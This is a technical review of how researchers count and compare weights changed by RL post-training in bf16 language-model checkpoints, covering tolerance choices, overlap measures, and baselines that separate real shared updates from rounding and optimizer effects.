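### Three definitions of a changed weight

Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as changed if its stored value moved by more than 10⁻⁵, a tolerance they borrow from PyTorch's default for checking gradients. Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance, requiring the difference to exceed 10⁻³ of the larger value. Distinct bf16 numbers always differ by at least 2⁻⁸ (about 0.39%) of the larger value, so this definition treats two weights as equal only if all their bits match. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) requires a change of more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same base matrix.

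The next table applies the three definitions to the smallest change bf16 can record at each weight size. The weights in the example matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, so Verma's threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

| Weight | Smallest stored change | Fixed, 10⁻⁵ | Relative, 10⁻³ | 1% of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | unchanged | changed | unchanged |
| 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | unchanged | changed | unchanged |
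| 0.002 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | changed | changed | unchanged |
| 0.02 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | changed | changed | unchanged |
| 0.04 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | changed | changed | changed |

The fixed and relative tolerances give different results only for weights smaller than 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. Above that size, every change bf16 can record is larger than 10⁻⁵. A weight of 0.0005 has to move three grid values before the fixed tolerance counts it as changed, which takes about ten steps of 10⁻⁶ instead of the two that the relative tolerance requires. In a more extreme case from Zhu and colleagues, a weight that goes from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ has doubled and moved about 134 grid spacings, but the fixed tolerance counts it as unchanged.

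They also warn that a fixed tolerance can overcount. Their example is 1024.001 and 1024.002, which differ by more than 10⁻⁵ but round to the same bf16 number. This can't happen between two bf16 checkpoints, because neither value exists in that format. For such checkpoints, the fixed tolerance always selects a subset of the weights whose bits changed. It leaves out small changes to small weights, the ones RL's tiny steps can alter soonest.

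The share of changed weights that a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ leaves out varies widely between models. Mukherjee and colleagues recounted twelve checkpoints at several tolerances. The tightest, 10⁻⁸, is close to requiring identical bits for a weight to count as unchanged. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of weights counted as changed at 10⁻⁸ that no longer count at 10⁻⁵. KTO, like DPO, is a preference-tuning algorithm, and PPO is the older RL algorithm that GRPO is based on.

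| Checkpoint | Algorithm | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ | Changed weights lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% | 1% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 75.3% | 77.0% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% | 22% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% | 60% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% | 86% |

The choice of tolerance hardly affects the count for the DeepSeek model, but for Eurus-7b-kto the looser tolerance excludes most of the updated weights. Since bf16 can record a change of 10⁻⁵ or less only in weights with a magnitude below about 0.002, at least 24% of that model's weights must be that small. The recount also weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' best-known claim, that RL updates only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, because at the tightest tolerance between 12% and 50% of the weights had changed across the twelve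 checkpoints.

Verma reports the opposite extreme. With a threshold of 1% of the standard deviation, 0.00% of the weights had changed, both in a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full fine-tuning and in a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with LoRA. Verma concludes that RL makes tiny shifts throughout the model rather than training a distinct subnetwork.

The measurement shows that the individual changes were small, but not whether they were spread evenly or concentrated in some of the weights. With a standard deviation of 0.02 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight would have to move the same way for 200 steps in a row to reach the threshold, so we would expect a count near zero from a run of that length. The count would also be zero if a fifth of the weights had each moved by half the threshold and the rest had not moved.

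Verma recommends selecting a fixed share of the weights instead, such as the 5%, 10% or 30% that moved most. This guarantees a non-empty set of the same size in every run. It works poorly on bf16 checkpoints, though, because rounding distorts the ranking. If a weight of 0.02 and a weight of 0.0005 both move by 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, the stored change is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the first and about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the second. If both move by 6 × 10⁻⁵, the stored change for the first is zero. Many weights of similar size will also tie exactly, because their stored values moved by the same single grid step.

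### Why RL looks sparse and SFT does not

With the fixed tolerance, Mukherjee and colleagues report that RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged in their main set of checkpoints, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. With the relative tolerance, Zhu and colleagues report 36.3% to 91.7% for RL and 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The different tolerances explain only part of the difference between the RL figures, because the two groups examined different checkpoints. Training length may explain some of the rest, since the two lowest RL values in Zhu and colleagues' list belong to the ProRL models, which trained for thousands of steps. But length alone doesn't determine how many weights change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86.0% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps, measured with the fixed tolerance.

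The gap between RL and SFT is large under both definitions, but it may not come from the algorithms. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers, filtered for quality, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on texts unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that the share of unchanged weights depends mainly on how close the training data is to what the model already produces. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made little difference in their GRPO runs, where 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

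The learning rate is another likely cause. RL typically uses a lower learning rate than SFT because larger updates destabilize RL training. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO experiments, training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the stored value of a weight of 0.02 changes after about six steps in one direction, compared with 61 at 10⁻⁶. When Zhu and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. A fair comparison between RL and SFT would therefore match the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the data.

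Higher precision has a similar effect. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, considered sparse updates as a possible reason that RL makes a model forget less than SFT does, but found that sparsity did not consistently track forgetting. Zhu and colleagues cite them for the finding that sparsity mostly vanishes when training stores its weights in 32 bits, with no gain in task performance. Miahi and Belilovsky describe the same result more strongly, writing that 32-bit training eliminates sparsity. Under either description, a sparse bf16 delta is poor evidence that RL left the other weights alone. Zhu and colleagues still attribute the sparsity to a deeper preference for certain weights, which rounding only makes visible, but a count of changed weights can't establish that.

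A bf16 count is still useful for finding the weights that make a model deployed in bf16 behave differently from its base, because a master weight that moves without changing its rounded value doesn't affect the model's output. But the count can't identify every weight that training updated, and Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that training updates nearly all of them.

### A procedure for measuring change

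Whoever runs the training should save the 32-bit master weights before exporting the model to bf16, because exporting rounds the weights and converting the file back to 32 bits does not recover the lost precision. A base model stored in bf16 can be converted to 32 bits without loss, since every bf16 number also exists in the 32-bit format.

Runs should be compared at the same precision. If one run was saved only in bf16, the others should be rounded to bf16 before counting; otherwise a 32-bit run will seem to have changed nearly every weight. The learning rate and number of steps should be reported with every sparsity figure, because they largely determine how many weights could have crossed a rounding boundary.

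It is safest to report the updated set under several definitions: weights whose stored bits changed, weights that moved by more than 10⁻⁵, and the 1%, 10% and 30% of weights that moved most. A finding that holds under only one definition may be a product of that definition. It also helps to report the share of changed weights separately for small, medium and large base weights, because two runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, and rounding alone can make their updated sets overlap.

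Some measures need no threshold, such as each layer's share of the summed squares of ΔW, the cosine between two deltas, and the correlation between the sizes of the changes in two runs. They still work best on 32-bit weights. If two runs both raise a weight of 0.02 by 5 × 10⁻⁵, in bf16 both changes round to zero, so the shared change adds nothing to the cosine.

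## Measuring overlap, from layers down to single weights

Once we know which weights each run changed, we can compare the runs at several levels of detail. The simplest way is to count the changed weights in each layer.

### Layers and matrices

Full-parameter RL changes some weights almost everywhere in a model. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of unchanged weights in every layer and type of matrix for one DPO model and one PRIME model. The share was similar throughout, except in the normalization weights, which hardly changed.

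*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in on-policy distillation. As in RL, the model learns from answers it writes itself, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token, whereas in RL a program rewards the final answer. The large matrices changed throughout the network, and no type of matrix consistently changed most.

RL would also produce an even profile if it scattered its changes at random, so two runs with even profiles may not have changed any of the same weights. If each run changes 20% of the weights in every matrix, their profiles match perfectly, but the runs could have changed exactly the same weights or entirely different ones.

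The choice of statistic can exaggerate the agreement further. Suppose a model has four layers. Run A has 24%, 26%, 24% and 26% of its changed weights in them, and run B has 26%, 24%, 26% and 24%. The cosine similarity between these profiles is 0.997. Their correlation, which subtracts each profile's average first, is −1 because the layers with more changes in one run have fewer in the other.

Uneven profiles would be more informative. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and LoRA, and found that layers and matrix types contributed very unequally. Guided by these measurements, they retrained the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on programming, adapting only its first two and last two layers. The retrained model scored 10.1% on the APPS programming benchmark, compared with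 6.3% after the earlier RL training and 8.8% before any RL.

The uneven profile that Ghosh and colleagues found doesn't contradict the even ones, because they measured how far the weights moved rather than how many changed, and they used LoRA. If the same uneven profile recurred across seeds, it would be evidence that RL favours certain layers. They trained with two seeds, which would be enough for a first check.

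### Measures of shared weights

Comparing two runs weight by weight requires three numbers: the share of all weights that the first run changed (p), the share that the second changed (q), and the share that both changed (c). If the two sets of changed weights were independent, c would be very close to pq.

| Measure | Formula | Value under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a share of run 1's set | c / p | q |
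| Overlap, as a share of run 2's set | c / q | p |
| Jaccard overlap | c / (p + q − c) | pq / (p + q − pq) |
| Mask correlation | (c − pq) / √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)] | 0 |

If run 1 changes 40 of a model's 100 weights, run 2 changes 20, and both change 12, the overlap is 30% of run 1's set and 60% of run 2's. Jaccard overlap divides the 12 shared weights by the 48 that at least one run changed, which gives 0.25. If the two sets were independent, the expected overlap would be 8 weights, which gives 20%, 40% and 0.15 for the three measures.

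The mask correlation is the ordinary correlation between two update masks, and it corrects for chance. In this example it is 0.20. When both runs have the same density, the formula simplifies to

mask correlation = (overlap − density) / (1 − density)

With equal densities, a value of 0.2 is what we would get if the two runs made the same choice, to change the weight or not, at 20% of the positions and chose independently at the rest.

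For more than two runs, Zhu and colleagues use the consensus ratio, which is the fraction of runs that changed a given weight. Its average over all weights always equals the average fraction of weights changed per run, so only its spread can show whether the runs agree. The five public checkpoints they compared changed between 46% and 64% of the weights. If the changes were statistically independent across checkpoints, about 4.7% of the weights would have changed in all five and 1.8% in none. Larger shares in both groups would show that the runs tend to change the same weights.

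### Overlap between DPO runs

Mukherjee and colleagues compared three pairs of runs. The expected overlap in the last column is the density of the other run.

| What differed | Densities | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

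The seed and data comparisons both used DPO on a single 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The 60.5% overlap between the two seeds corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.22 expected by chance, and a mask correlation of 0.38. The runs are clearly related but far from identical, even though the seed probably changed little more than the data order.

A shared preference for certain layers could not produce this much overlap on its own. If both runs placed their changes at random within each matrix, they would reach 60.5% overlap only if the matrices had very different densities, for example with 7% of weights changed in half of the matrices and 66% in the other half. Mukherjee and colleagues found much more even densities in their DPO model, so most of the overlap must arise within the matrices.

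The data comparison is harder to interpret because the two runs changed such different numbers of weights. Of the weights that changed in training on the PRIME data, 67.1% also changed in training on the Tulu data. This is higher than the 60.5% between seeds, although the expected value is 36.7% in both cases. The difference in the number of changed weights is probably the reason, since it would be odd if changing the data made two runs agree more than changing only the seed. The PRIME run changed less than half as many weights as the Tulu run, probably mostly weights that change easily, which another run is also most likely to change. Comparing the runs at equal density would remove this effect.

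When Mukherjee and colleagues changed seed, data and algorithm together, they used a different base model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT. They trained it with DPO and compared the result with the public PRIME checkpoint. Of the three comparisons, only this one involves online RL, in which the model trains on answers it samples during training, and only the PRIME run used it.

They suggest that researchers could use an algorithm that needs little compute, such as DPO, to find which weights get updated, then train only those weights with an algorithm that needs more. But only 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed also changed under DPO, so a mask from the DPO run would freeze about two thirds of them. It would take a training experiment to find out whether freezing those weights hurts performance.

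*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) should not count as independent evidence. It looks like a replication of the work by Mukherjee and colleagues, but nothing in it points to new training runs. It reports the same pair of seeds, 42 and 123, and all six overlap figures match theirs to the decimal. The benchmark scores for training only the updated set also match. The paper is also inconsistent about the chance overlap between seeds, which is about 20% in the text and 36.7% in the table.

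### Five checkpoints and a pattern of stripes

Zhu and colleagues compared five public checkpoints. In the 13th block, the average Jaccard overlap ranged from 0.55 for the output matrix to 0.60 for the value matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

These values are higher than the 0.43 between the two DPO seeds, but the checkpoints also changed more of their weights. If we assume the five runs changed equal fractions of their weights, the mask correlation is roughly 0.30 to 0.37 across the seven matrix types, slightly below the 0.38 between the seeds. The output matrix has the lowest Jaccard overlap of the seven but the highest mask correlation, because the runs changed fewer of its weights. The two studies used different models and tolerances, so the comparison is only approximate, but masks from different RL projects seem almost as strongly correlated as those from two DPO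 runs with different seeds.

Zhu and colleagues also mapped the consensus ratio for each position in a matrix. The weights that most runs changed form stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. Each of these rows produces one of the numbers an attention head works with, and each of these columns takes in one of the numbers a head has produced, so the stripes mark particular coordinates inside the heads. The amount of change varied both between heads and within them.

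A consensus map combines the runs, so it can't show whether each run has the stripes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) display the mask from each run separately on their project page, and the same stripes recur.

To find out when the stripes appear, they trained the same base model themselves and recorded the share of changed weights in each row of the query matrix and each column of the output matrix after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps. More weights changed as training went on, but the peaks and troughs stayed in the same places. Some of this persistence is expected, because a weight that differs from its starting value at step 240 will often still differ at step 720. It is more telling that the peaks in this run matched the stripes in the five public checkpoints, none of which came from it.

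Similar stripes appeared in Llama and Mistral models, which suggests that striping is common, though stripe positions can't be matched across unrelated models. Stripes also make the overlap figures harder to interpret. If two runs concentrate their changes in the same rows, they will share more changed weights than independence predicts, even if the changes are random within each row, so the overlap needs a stricter baseline.

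### Overlap without a reward

Yu and colleagues compared four pairs of runs, rounding all checkpoints to bf16 first and counting changes larger than 10⁻⁵. Overlap was 2.26 to 3.06 times its expected value in every pair.

One pair consisted of the public RL model DeepScaleR and a distillation run. Both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the base model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Of the weights that changed in distillation, 67.5% had also changed in DeepScaleR, against 22.1% expected by chance. However, DeepScaleR was also the teacher in the distillation run. The distilled model learned to imitate a model that RL had produced from the same starting weights, so some similarity between their changes is unsurprising.

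Their comparison on Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that also takes images, avoids this problem. The distillation run used a separate 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, and the RL run used verifiable rewards on the same geometry problems. This pair had the lowest ratio of the four, 2.26, but its overlap was still well above chance.

The other two pairs each consisted of two distillation runs. The pair with different teachers had 2.60 times the expected overlap, and the pair with different training problems had 2.40 times. Yu and colleagues kept their training library's default seed settings throughout, so runs on the same problems may also have used them in the same order.

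These results suggest that runs can change many of the same weights without a sparse reward, but they don't show what causes the overlap. One possible cause is training on the model's own answers, which RL and distillation both do. Another is the optimizer settings, since Yu and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for distillation, which is also common for RL. None of the four pairs includes an SFT run. If SFT from the same base model overlapped just as much with RL at equal density, the overlap would have little to do with training on the model's own answers.

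### Why ratios to chance can mislead

The ratio of overlap to its expected value depends heavily on density, so it can mislead when used to compare studies. Suppose two runs have a mask correlation of 0.4, a measure of their agreement beyond chance. If each run changes 10% of the weights, 46% of the weights changed in one also change in the other, which is 4.6 times the expected value. If each changes 60%, the overlap is 76%, only 1.3 times the expected value, even though the correlation is still 0.4.

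The ratio also cannot exceed one divided by the larger density, because two runs cannot share more weights than the smaller updated set contains. The table below gives this limit and the mask correlation, both calculated from the published overlaps and densities.

| Study | What differed | Densities | Ratio to chance | Highest possible ratio | Mask correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Seed | 37%, 37% | 1.65 | 2.7 | 0.38 |
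| Mukherjee and colleagues | Data | 37%, 15% | 1.83 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Seed, data and algorithm | 13%, 23% | 2.57 | 4.3 | 0.33 |
| Yu and colleagues | RL or distillation, 1.5B model | 22%, 17% | 3.06 | 4.5 | 0.49 |
| Yu and colleagues | RL or distillation, image model | 12%, 33% | 2.26 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Yu and colleagues | Teacher | 17%, 30% | 2.60 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Yu and colleagues | Data | 30%, 30% | 2.40 | 3.3 | 0.60 |

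The ratio and the mask correlation rank pairs of runs differently. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the ratio is highest for the pair that differs in seed, data and algorithm, and lowest for the pair that differs only in seed, yet the seed-only pair has the highest correlation. Among Yu and colleagues' pairs, the two distillation runs on different data have one of the lower ratios but by far the highest correlation.

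Mask correlation also has a weakness, because it can reach 1 only if the two masks have the same density. For the DPO runs on different data, the highest possible value is 0.54, so their correlation of 0.26 is 48% of the maximum. The seed pair had a correlation of 0.38 out of a possible 1. Which pair agreed better therefore depends on whether a difference in density counts as disagreement.

Such results would be easier to compare if researchers used checkpoints with similar densities, for example by choosing the training step at which each run has changed 20% of its weights. Publishing p, q and c for every matrix would also help, since all the pairwise measures can be calculated from these three numbers.

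### The missing seed comparison

The most informative baseline for RLVR would be two online runs that differ only in seed. None of the overlap figures above comes from such a pair. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the seed under DPO, Zhu and colleagues compared public checkpoints that differ in many ways, and Yu and colleagues varied the algorithm, teacher and data.

Zhu and colleagues come closest in a control for another experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared the weights that changed with those that changed in what they call "another independent run". They describe the overlap as high but don't say whether the runs differed only in their seed.

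*To Mix or To Merge* has the best-matched online runs in different domains. Its five GRPO runs, on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use, all started from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model. Each took 400 steps with 128 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. But each domain had only one seed, so we can't tell from these runs how much more two mathematics runs would overlap with each other than with a programming run.

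Four seeds, the number Miahi and Belilovsky used in their GRPO experiments, would give six pairs for that comparison. If the mask correlation between seeds were about 0.4, the correlations between different RL recipes would already be near the practical maximum, and the data and algorithm would have little effect on which weights change. If it were closer to 0.8, differences in data and algorithm would account for much of the disagreement between recipes.

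## Building baselines that rule out trivial overlap

Two RL runs can change many of the same weights for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Some weights change more easily than others. For instance, bf16 stores small numbers on a finer grid, so smaller updates can change them. The usual baseline ignores such differences. Mukherjee and colleagues, Balashov, and Yu and colleagues all compared each overlap with the overlap expected if each run's changed weights were a uniform random sample from the whole model. Zhu and colleagues computed a separate baseline for each matrix, but still treated all the weights within a matrix as equally likely to change.

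### Why a uniform baseline is easy to beat

Suppose that weight i changes with probability pᵢ in every run, and that the runs are otherwise independent. Both of two runs then change weight i with probability pᵢ², so the expected overlap is

overlap = mean of p² / mean of p = mean of p + (variance of p / mean of p)

If every weight has the same probability of being changed, the variance is zero and the overlap equals the density, which is the uniform baseline. Any variation in probability between weights raises the overlap above this baseline. The examples below all have a mean density of 0.367, like the two DPO runs that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with different seeds.

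| Probability for half the weights | Probability for the other half | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.134 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.034 | 0.67 |

The observed overlap between the seeds was 0.605, which is lower than in the last row. So two runs can overlap this much even if all they share is that the same half of the weights changes easily in both.

Under this model, the mask correlation is the variance of p divided by its largest possible value, which is the mean of p times one minus that mean. The correlation of 0.38 between seeds would imply that stable differences between weights explain 38% of the variation in which weights change, and chance explains the rest.

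If two runs use different recipes, a weight may have a different probability of changing in each, p in the first and q in the second. The overlap, as a share of the first run's set, is then mean(q) + cov(p, q) / mean(p). This exceeds the uniform baseline, mean(q), whenever the weights more likely to change under one recipe also tend to be more likely to change under the other.

An overlap above the uniform baseline therefore shows only that some weights are more likely to change than others. We still have to find out what a weight's probability of changing depends on. We can build a stricter baseline by letting this probability depend on a known feature, such as the weight's size, and recomputing the expected overlap.

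Statistical significance doesn't help here because even a negligible excess over random overlap is significant. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at this density, the overlap between two random sets varies by only about 0.015 percentage points.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* gives an example in which random noise is too weak a baseline. It compared the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B with what looked like its base model, but the two sets of weights had a cosine of 0.00, so they were unrelated. Their difference still looked like a fine-tuning update when compared with random noise. Its stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate a matrix, was 0.077 of the maximum, close to 0.080 for the real SFT update and far below 0.336 for noise.

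### How much overlap rounding could produce

A rough calculation shows whether weight size alone could make the probabilities vary enough. If the base weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, their median size is 0.013, within the range of 0.010 to 0.018 that Miahi and Belilovsky measured in five models. Suppose each run adds to every weight a random amount from one normal distribution, regardless of the weight's size or position, and rounds the result to bf16. If the typical movement is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, each run changes 36.7% of the stored weights.

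| Size of base weight | Share of weights | Movement needed to change it | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.031 | 12% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ or more | Under 0.1% |
| 0.016 to 0.031 | 32% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% |
| 0.008 to 0.016 | 26% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 39% |
| 0.004 to 0.008 | 15% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 67% |
| 0.002 to 0.004 | 8% | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 83% |
| Below 0.002 | 8% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ or less | 94% |

The formula gives an expected overlap of 63%, even though the weight changes in the two runs are unrelated. With the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ that Mukherjee and colleagues used, it gives 59%, close to the 60.5% they observed.

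For the query matrix that Zhu and colleagues examined in the five public checkpoints, the same calculation gives a uniform baseline of 0.43 for Jaccard overlap, compared with an observed value of 0.58. Random movements followed by rounding give about 0.55 at that density.

These figures depend on the assumed distribution of movements. A Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values, lowers the 63% to 58% and the 0.55 to 0.52. Real weights aren't exactly normal either. The calculation shows that rounding could account for most of the excess over chance in the published overlaps, but determining whether it did requires a baseline computed from the actual base weights.

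### Four baselines, from loose to strict

The loosest useful baseline matches each matrix's density, the fraction of its weights that a run changed. The expected number of shared weights in a matrix is its number of weights multiplied by the two runs' densities. The baseline is the sum of these numbers across matrices, divided by the total number of weights the first run changed. It includes any overlap that comes from both runs concentrating their changes in the same layers or types of matrix. It requires only the densities, so researchers can compute it from published tables.

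A stricter baseline also preserves how many weights each run changed in every row and column, which accounts for the stripes that Zhu and colleagues found. It comes from making many random swaps in each run's real mask. Each swap takes two changed weights at opposite corners of a rectangle whose other two corners are unchanged, then marks the changed corners as unchanged and the unchanged corners as changed. This makes the pattern more random while keeping every row and column total the same. The overlap between the two shuffled masks gives one baseline value, and repeating the whole procedure gives several.

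If the observed overlap is no higher than this baseline, the runs may still have changed the same rows and columns, which would itself be a finding. But there would be no overlap in individual weights beyond what the shared rows and columns explain.

The third baseline groups the weights of each matrix by their size in the base model. The groups should have boundaries at powers of two, where bf16 spacing doubles, with several groups between consecutive powers. As with matrices, the expected overlap is the number of weights in each group times the two densities, summed over all groups and divided by the number of weights the first run changed. The groups need to be large because if each contained a single weight, the baseline would reproduce the observed overlap exactly, whatever had caused it.

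To account for stripes and weight size together, a researcher can fit a logistic regression for each run that uses a weight's size, row and column to predict whether it changed. Multiplying the two runs' predicted probabilities at each position and adding up the products gives the expected number of weights changed in both runs.

It is useful to report how much of the excess overlap a baseline explains:

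share explained = (baseline − uniform baseline) / (observed − uniform baseline)

In the rough calculation for the query matrix, this is (0.55 − 0.43) / (0.58 − 0.43), or 80%.

None of the four overlap studies appears to include a baseline matched on weight size. The closest published work predicts when rounding will leave a weight's stored value unchanged after an update. Miahi and Belilovsky used weight size to predict how many weights keep their stored value in a single step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* uses only the weights to calculate what share of them an update of a given size cannot change in either direction. An update of 10⁻⁵ cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004, and 88% of the weights in the action-generating part of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, are larger than that. Neither study uses its prediction to compute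 the overlap between runs.

### Simulating a run that learns nothing

The strictest baseline that needs no further training simulates both runs' updates by shuffling the real ones, which requires both runs' 32-bit weights. This means randomly shuffling the entries of each run's 32-bit delta within each matrix, with a different shuffle for each run, then adding each shuffled delta to the base weights separately, rounding to bf16 and computing the overlap between the two simulated runs. Each simulated run keeps the real run's movements but puts them in random positions, so any remaining overlap comes from the base weights and rounding. Shuffling only within rows would also preserve the differences between rows.

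The baseline must add each weight's own movement to its base value and then round the sum. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* simulated rounding as independent errors in the two checkpoints and warned that this exaggerates the effect of rounding, because a weight that barely moves gets the same error in both, making its stored difference exactly zero.

A fuller simulation replaces the gradients with random numbers and passes them through the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and rounding. Suppose Adam receives independent random gradients of constant typical size for 400 steps, at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The steps add up like a random walk, so a typical weight ends about 2 × 10⁻⁵ from its starting value, which is √400, or 20, times the learning rate. With a 32-bit master copy and the same normally distributed weights as before, about 22% of the stored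 weights would change. Two such runs would share 60% of their changed weights, compared with 22% under the uniform baseline. Adam could therefore produce sparse updates that overlap heavily even when the gradients are random.

Real RL gradients may resemble noise more than expected. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine between Adam's running average of past gradients and the next gradient, and found 0.997 in SFT but −0.007 in RL. A weak but consistent push could still matter, because its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. The simulation should therefore be calibrated to match the spread of movements in the real run.

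The baseline must also use the same precision settings as the runs being compared. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) notes that without a 32-bit master copy, weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never change. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at most about 2% of the normally distributed weights in the example can change, and they are the same weights in every run. If each run changed a random half of them, the overlap would be 50%, compared with 1% under the uniform baseline. In the first round of experiments in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed because of this problem. When the weights were kept in 32 bits, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

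The learning rate has to match too. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the share of weights changed by direct bf16 updates rises with the learning rate until it levels off.

### Controls that need new training runs

Simulated noise lacks the structure of real gradients. A language model's gradients may be consistently more stable in some rows than in others, regardless of the task. Training the same base model on a different task preserves this structure.

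The simplest such control is SFT on the same prompts, with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. It helps to run two versions, one on answers from people or another model and one on the model's own correct answers, and compare them to see any effect of training on the model's own text. All comparisons should use the same density, for example the 20% of weights that moved most.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* used controls like these when comparing leading output directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32. Runs on different kinds of data, such as instructions and Python code, still overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for random subspaces. Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on what the model was learning, unlike in SmolLM2.

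To test whether the reward matters, one can run RL with rewards that carry no information about correctness. One option is a random reward, such as a coin flip for each answer. Another is to shuffle the real rewards among the answers to the same prompt. Shuffling is the better control for GRPO because it keeps each group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the same set of advantages. For example, if one of four answers is correct, shuffling gives its advantage of +1.73 to one of the four at random.

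With shuffled rewards, the expected gradient at any point in training is zero, apart from effects such as GRPO's limit on how far probabilities can move. But the gradient from each batch is not zero, and Adam turns small gradients into ordinary-sized steps, so the weights keep changing even without a useful signal.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on mathematics benchmarks after RL with random or incorrect rewards, and suggests that the training activates memorized answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

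The effect of random rewards also depends on the starting checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, starting from the same LoRA weights. One improved more on average, and its results varied more. A random-reward run is therefore an informative control only if the researcher reports how the model's performance changed. If the model improved as much with random rewards as with real ones, finding similar weight changes in both runs wouldn't show that those changes are unrelated to the improvement.

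No published study appears to compare which weights RLVR updates when rewards are real and when they are random. The closest experiment, again in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, used DPO. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained a control on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences chose the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, so the control had learned no overall preference.

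The leading subspaces of the updates from the real run and the control nevertheless overlapped by 0.27, almost as much as those from two runs with real preferences and different seeds (0.28). The cosine similarity between the real run and the control was 0.040, compared with 0.084 between the two real runs. This suggests that the preference signal affected the direction of the changes more than the subspace they used.

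The comparison is confounded because the control trained on all the same pairs as the first real run, whereas the two real runs shared only 16% of theirs. The control's cosine with the second real run was just 0.001. There was also only one control run. An RLVR version should use the same prompts in every run and several seeds for each kind of reward.

The last control removes the effect of rounding by repeating the comparison on 32-bit deltas. Almost every weight changes in 32 bits, so the researcher compares the weights that moved furthest, for example the top 37% in each run. If the overlap falls to the uniform baseline, rounding had produced it, but if it stays high, the same weights do move further in both runs.

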